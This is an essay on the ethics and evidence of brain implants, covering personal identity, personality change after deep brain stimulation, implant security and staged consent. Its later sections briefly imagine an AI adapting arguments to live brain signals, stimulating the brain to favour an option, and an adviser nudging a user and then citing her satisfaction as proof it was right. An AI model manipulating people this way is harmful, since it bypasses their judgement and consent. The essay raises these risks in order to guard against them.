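In Horgan's interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines a shop selling "Merge", a series of enhancements that moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the mind depends on a working brain, replacing too much of the brain with microchips would at some point kill the customer, a risk Schneider calls "brain drain". She also warns that microchips may not be able to support consciousness, in which case the customer's experience could fade or end.

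Whether she is right depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers still dispute.

| View | What survival requires | Gradual replacement by chips | The same brain with new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Enough of the living brain or body | The person dies at some point | The person survives |
| Psychological | Overlapping memories, intentions and character | The person survives if these carry over | Depends on how much changes, and how fast |
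| Soul | The same immaterial soul | No physical test could settle it | No physical test could settle it |
| Derek Parfit's | Identity matters less than how strongly the earlier and later minds are connected | A matter of degree | A matter of degree |

Supporters of the psychological view can point out that the brain replaces most of its molecules without anyone dying. Opponents reply that a computer could copy a woman's memories while she is still alive, and the copy would plainly not be her. Parfit answers that the copy might still preserve much of what she has reason to care about.

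Schneider would stick to slow, biological enhancements to be safe. Going slowly helps if survival depends on psychological connections, but not if chips cannot be conscious, since someone who lost 1% of their brain a month would still have lost all of it after a hundred months. She says she might risk some brain chips if she were about to die of a brain tumour anyway.

Today's implants add electrodes and replace almost no tissue, so even the biological view gives little reason to fear that they end a life. A change in values is a more immediate concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites studies in which people regarded moral character and personality as most central to who someone is. By that standard, Nadia could gain infrared vision and remain herself, but losing her kindness would change her much more.

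### Personality after deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation provides the best evidence on such changes, because doctors can switch the current off and ask the patient again. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, distinguish two possible effects. Stimulation can alter whether a patient can make a decision, and it can alter which option a capable patient prefers, for instance by changing their mood or tolerance of risk.

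In one reported case, a man with Parkinson's disease lost the ability to make his own decisions when his brain stimulator was on and had to enter a psychiatric hospital. With it off, he could decide but had disabling symptoms. Doctors therefore asked him while it was off, and he chose to have it turned back on, knowing that he would live in the hospital and lose his competence again. His choice shows that a clear-headed person may accept a change that most people would dread if the alternative is bad enough.

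Gilbert and colleagues found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or related traits. This figure doesn't show what share of patients changed. In their reply, *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues agreed that the changes seem relatively rare and that ethicists had given them disproportionate attention. The two groups disagreed about how much the cause matters. If a patient's tremor stops and his personality changes whenever the current is on, the current may have changed his personality directly or by relieving his illness. Pugh and colleagues argue that the change deserves attention either way.

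Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, likewise found little evidence that lasting traits change, but most of the studies they reviewed were small and only one was a randomised trial. The ethical debate has outpaced the data. A 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, covered 77 works, of which 65 were opinion pieces or literature reviews and only two reported original quantitative data.

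In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) asked patients with Parkinson's before surgery to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. In 49 pairs, the patient and a partner or other carer rated those characteristics before surgery and again after six and twelve months. Average ratings rose, and at six months 23 patients rated themselves substantially higher on at least one characteristic, while four rated themselves substantially lower. The carers' ratings gave similar figures.

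This is reassuring, and better evidence than a handful of dramatic cases. But with only four people out of 49, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 20%. The study also had no control group, and its main measure could miss an unwelcome new trait that nobody had listed, such as a passion for gambling.

A smaller study had less favourable results. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked 17 patients with electrodes, and their relatives, how the patients' personalities had changed, typically about four years after treatment began. Twelve patients said they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives saw more anxiety and emotional instability. But 15 other patients, who received medication through a pump instead, also reported changes, and 11 of their relatives saw more instability. The disease, its drugs or faulty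 memory could explain much of this.

Patients and families also disagree about what has changed. Eight of the 17 patients with electrodes thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less so. In *Subthalamic nucleus physiology is correlated with deep brain stimulation*, patients and families gave similar ratings before surgery, but afterwards families reported worse apathy and disinhibition than patients did. *Losing Meaning* notes that some patients deny any change, while others feel restored to an earlier, more energetic self. Relatives can notice changes that the patient misses, but they may also have grown used to how the illness changed the patient. A consent process should include their views without giving them a veto.

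### Why an evolved brain is hard to improve

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that the brain tolerates only a narrow range of changes, because each part evolved to work with the others as they are. He pointed to Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which parts of the back of the brain are smaller than usual while the frontal lobes are largely spared. People with it often struggle with shapes and arithmetic but are talkative and unusually trusting of strangers. One possible explanation is that signals from the frontal lobes dominate because the rest of the brain is weaker. Making one part stronger might upset the balance in a similar way.

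Small risks also add up. If each of 20 changes had a 95% chance of causing no serious problem, and the risks were independent, the chance of getting through all 20 would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Yudkowsky expects the true odds to get worse with each change, as the brain moves further from the conditions it evolved for.

Bostrom and Sandberg turned this kind of caution into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature*. An updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), tests any supposed improvement with the question "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" A proposal looks more promising if there is a good answer, and the paper describes three kinds of good answer.

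| Answer | Example in the paper | Possible brain enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions have changed | A bigger brain needs more energy, but food is now plentiful | Longer concentration on written work |
| Evolution lacked the means | It probably could not have made silicon chips | A radio receiver connected to the cortex |
| People want something evolution did not favour | Contraception | A calmer or happier mood |

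The test is a good check on careless optimism. Stimulants that reduce sleep, for example, do not clearly pass, because scientists poorly understand some of sleep's functions. The test is also stricter than it looks. Evolution could not have built an electronic compass, but it gave some animals a magnetic sense by other means, so its lack of electronics cannot explain why humans have no strong sense of north. Perhaps the sense would have been of too little benefit to human ancestors.

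Passing the test doesn't make an enhancement safe, and it has no bearing on consent. Nadia's implant passes easily because evolution selected for reproduction rather than peace of mind. But having the implant could change how she judges it.

### What better prediction could settle

A superintelligence could remove much of the medical uncertainty. It might predict which circuits Nadia's implant would disturb and adjust several at once to keep them in balance, as Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently capable AI could. It could also find earlier users who closely resembled her, whose reports would be more relevant to her.

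It might offer a preview by stimulating her brain for an hour. She could learn what calm feels like, but not what five years of calm would do to her friendships or ambitions. A preview long enough to show that might change her preferences. Simulating her in great detail would avoid changing them, but testing bad outcomes could harm the simulation if it were conscious.

Even with a perfect prediction, Nadia would still have to decide how much weight her present values deserve. If she knew for certain that she would be calmer, would stop writing music and would not miss it, she could still reasonably refuse. Better forecasts also would not help her decide which theory of personal identity to accept.

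### Threats to a connected brain

Consent also means little if someone else can secretly change the device afterwards. Schneider warns that without legal safeguards, companies could sell people's thoughts to the highest bidder and dictators could gain "the ultimate mind control device". Security researchers have found weaknesses in medical implants, but none that would allow anything close to mind control.

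In 2008, Halperin and colleagues used radio equipment in a laboratory to read data from an implantable heart defibrillator, turn off its treatment and trigger a shock. In 2018, Marin and colleagues tested a widely used neurostimulator and found that it exchanged data with the external device that programs it without encryption or any check on who was sending commands. In 2017, about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update to fix a security flaw.

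| Threat | What researchers or doctors have seen | What remains a projection |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | Unprotected signals from a neurostimulator | Recovering private thoughts from stolen recordings |
| A disabled device | A defibrillator's treatment switched off in a laboratory | Shutting down thousands of brain implants at once |
| Altered stimulation | Changed settings on a defibrillator; mania after doctors adjusted a brain stimulator | An attacker steering someone's decisions |
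| Persuasion | Chatbots changing people's stated opinions | An AI choosing its words by watching a listener's brain |

In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers mentioned effects on personality and identity, and one feared that someone could use stimulation to manipulate behaviour "either inadvertently or maliciously". Even a crude change in settings by an attacker could bring back a patient's symptoms or cause distress.

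Since 2023, US law has required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, and to list each device's software components. The FDA updated its guidance on these duties in 2025. For brain implants, some protection should be built into the hardware, such as a maximum current that no software can exceed and an off switch that works without a network. Designers also have to let an emergency doctor adjust the device quickly, which makes it harder to keep everyone else out.

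These measures mainly stop outsiders. A company with legitimate access could still send an update that made users slightly more content with the company. Users should therefore be asked to consent to changes in stimulation separately from ordinary security fixes, and an outside laboratory should be able to check what each update does.

Persuasion is harder to detect because nothing in the device has to change. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the UK, found that personalising messages increased persuasion much less than training a model to persuade did.

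An AI could learn far more about someone from live brain signals than from their age and politics. It could try an argument, detect doubt before the person spoke and switch to another argument. No one knows whether this would greatly increase its influence. If the same system could also stimulate the brain, it could attach a pleasant feeling to the option it favoured, which would bypass argument. The safest design would deny any system that advises or sells to the user access to the brain data and the stimulation controls.

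### A staged choice

If Nadia decides to try the implant, six safeguards could make her choice easier to reverse. The last column shows what goes wrong if the implant also takes away her wish to leave.

| Safeguard | How Nadia uses it | If she no longer wants removal |
|---|---|---|
| Trial period | She agrees to 30 days of stimulation | She asks to continue, so the trial must end automatically |
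| Reversible setting | She starts at a fifth of full strength and controls an off switch | She never uses the switch, so the clinic must schedule breaks |
| Independent adviser | She sees someone who earns nothing from the sale | The adviser may mistake contentment for success |
| Recorded prior wishes | She writes down which changes would make her want to stop | She may disown the record |
| Cooling-off time | She spends two weeks with the device off before deciding to keep it | It works only if the effect wears off |
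| Removal | She has the operation paid for in advance | The money sits unused |

Pugh and colleagues point out that a patient on tablets often decides whether to take the next one after the last has partly worn off, whereas an implant's stimulation is usually continuous. Without a planned break, Nadia would make every later decision about her implant while under its influence.

Meier and D'Sa recommend asking patients about treatment both with stimulation on and with it off. If Nadia wants to keep the implant in both states, that is fairly good evidence that the current is not producing her answer. If she wants it removed in both, it should be removed. The decision is difficult if she wants to keep the implant when stimulation is on but not when it is off.

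Switching off a brain implant does not always return a person to how they were before. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man with Parkinson's who became preoccupied with gambling after doctors activated additional electrode contacts. He refused to return for an adjustment, and police later picked him up for dangerous driving. When doctors turned the device off, his movement symptoms came back at once but the mania continued. An off period can also be misleading if withdrawal makes someone desperate to switch the device back on.

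### Who is giving consent

Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. Nadia might leave similar instructions about her music. Should a clinic obey them if the later Nadia, calm and apparently reasonable, tells it not to?

Doctors and families already face this question when someone with dementia seems happy with a life they once said they would not want. Following the earlier wishes respects the person who made the plan, but may impose those wishes on someone who no longer shares them. Enhancement has the advantage that people can agree on the rules before anything changes.

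During a short trial, Nadia's earlier wishes should carry more weight than those she expresses while the device is on, because she agreed to an experiment with an end date and switching off the current requires no surgery. Continuing should require her agreement after a proper break from stimulation. If the break does not restore her earlier state, a panel could use her recorded wishes to guide its decisions for a limited time, with the device at its lowest safe setting.

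That authority should weaken as the changed Nadia builds a life. After five years she may have a partner and a career that her earlier self never considered, and the debate over forced removal suggests that forcing an operation on her would be very hard to justify. The earlier Nadia therefore cannot count on removal. If an implant is likely to end the user's wish to leave, and the effect lasts after it is switched off, a clinic should treat the first use as irreversible. Regulators would have good reason to keep such a device out of ordinary trials. If minds are linked, it might also be unclear how many people need to give consent.

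### An adviser that could steer

Nadia might turn to a superintelligent adviser, which could explain the evidence better than any doctor and notice contradictions in what she said she wanted. During the trial, it could remind her that she had once called music the centre of her life. This would be valuable, especially to someone without a knowledgeable friend.

But the adviser would also choose which facts came first, and that order could act as a nudge, making one option more likely while leaving others open. Nudges are usually defended on the grounds that they leave people better off by their own judgement. Pettigrew argues that looking only at the future self's judgement fails when the choice changes that self. An adviser could nudge Nadia towards the implant and later cite her satisfaction as proof that it had been right, and it could perhaps do the same if it had nudged her away.

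Nadia's adviser must be independent of the manufacturer, but even an independent adviser could be biased towards a particular view of who she should become. A trial could test for this by giving two similar groups the same facts through different advisers, one instructed to make the best case for adoption and the other the best case against. If 70% of the first group adopted and 40% of the second, presentation alone would account for the 30-point difference. Nadia should see that figure, hear both cases and then have time to decide with neither adviser present.
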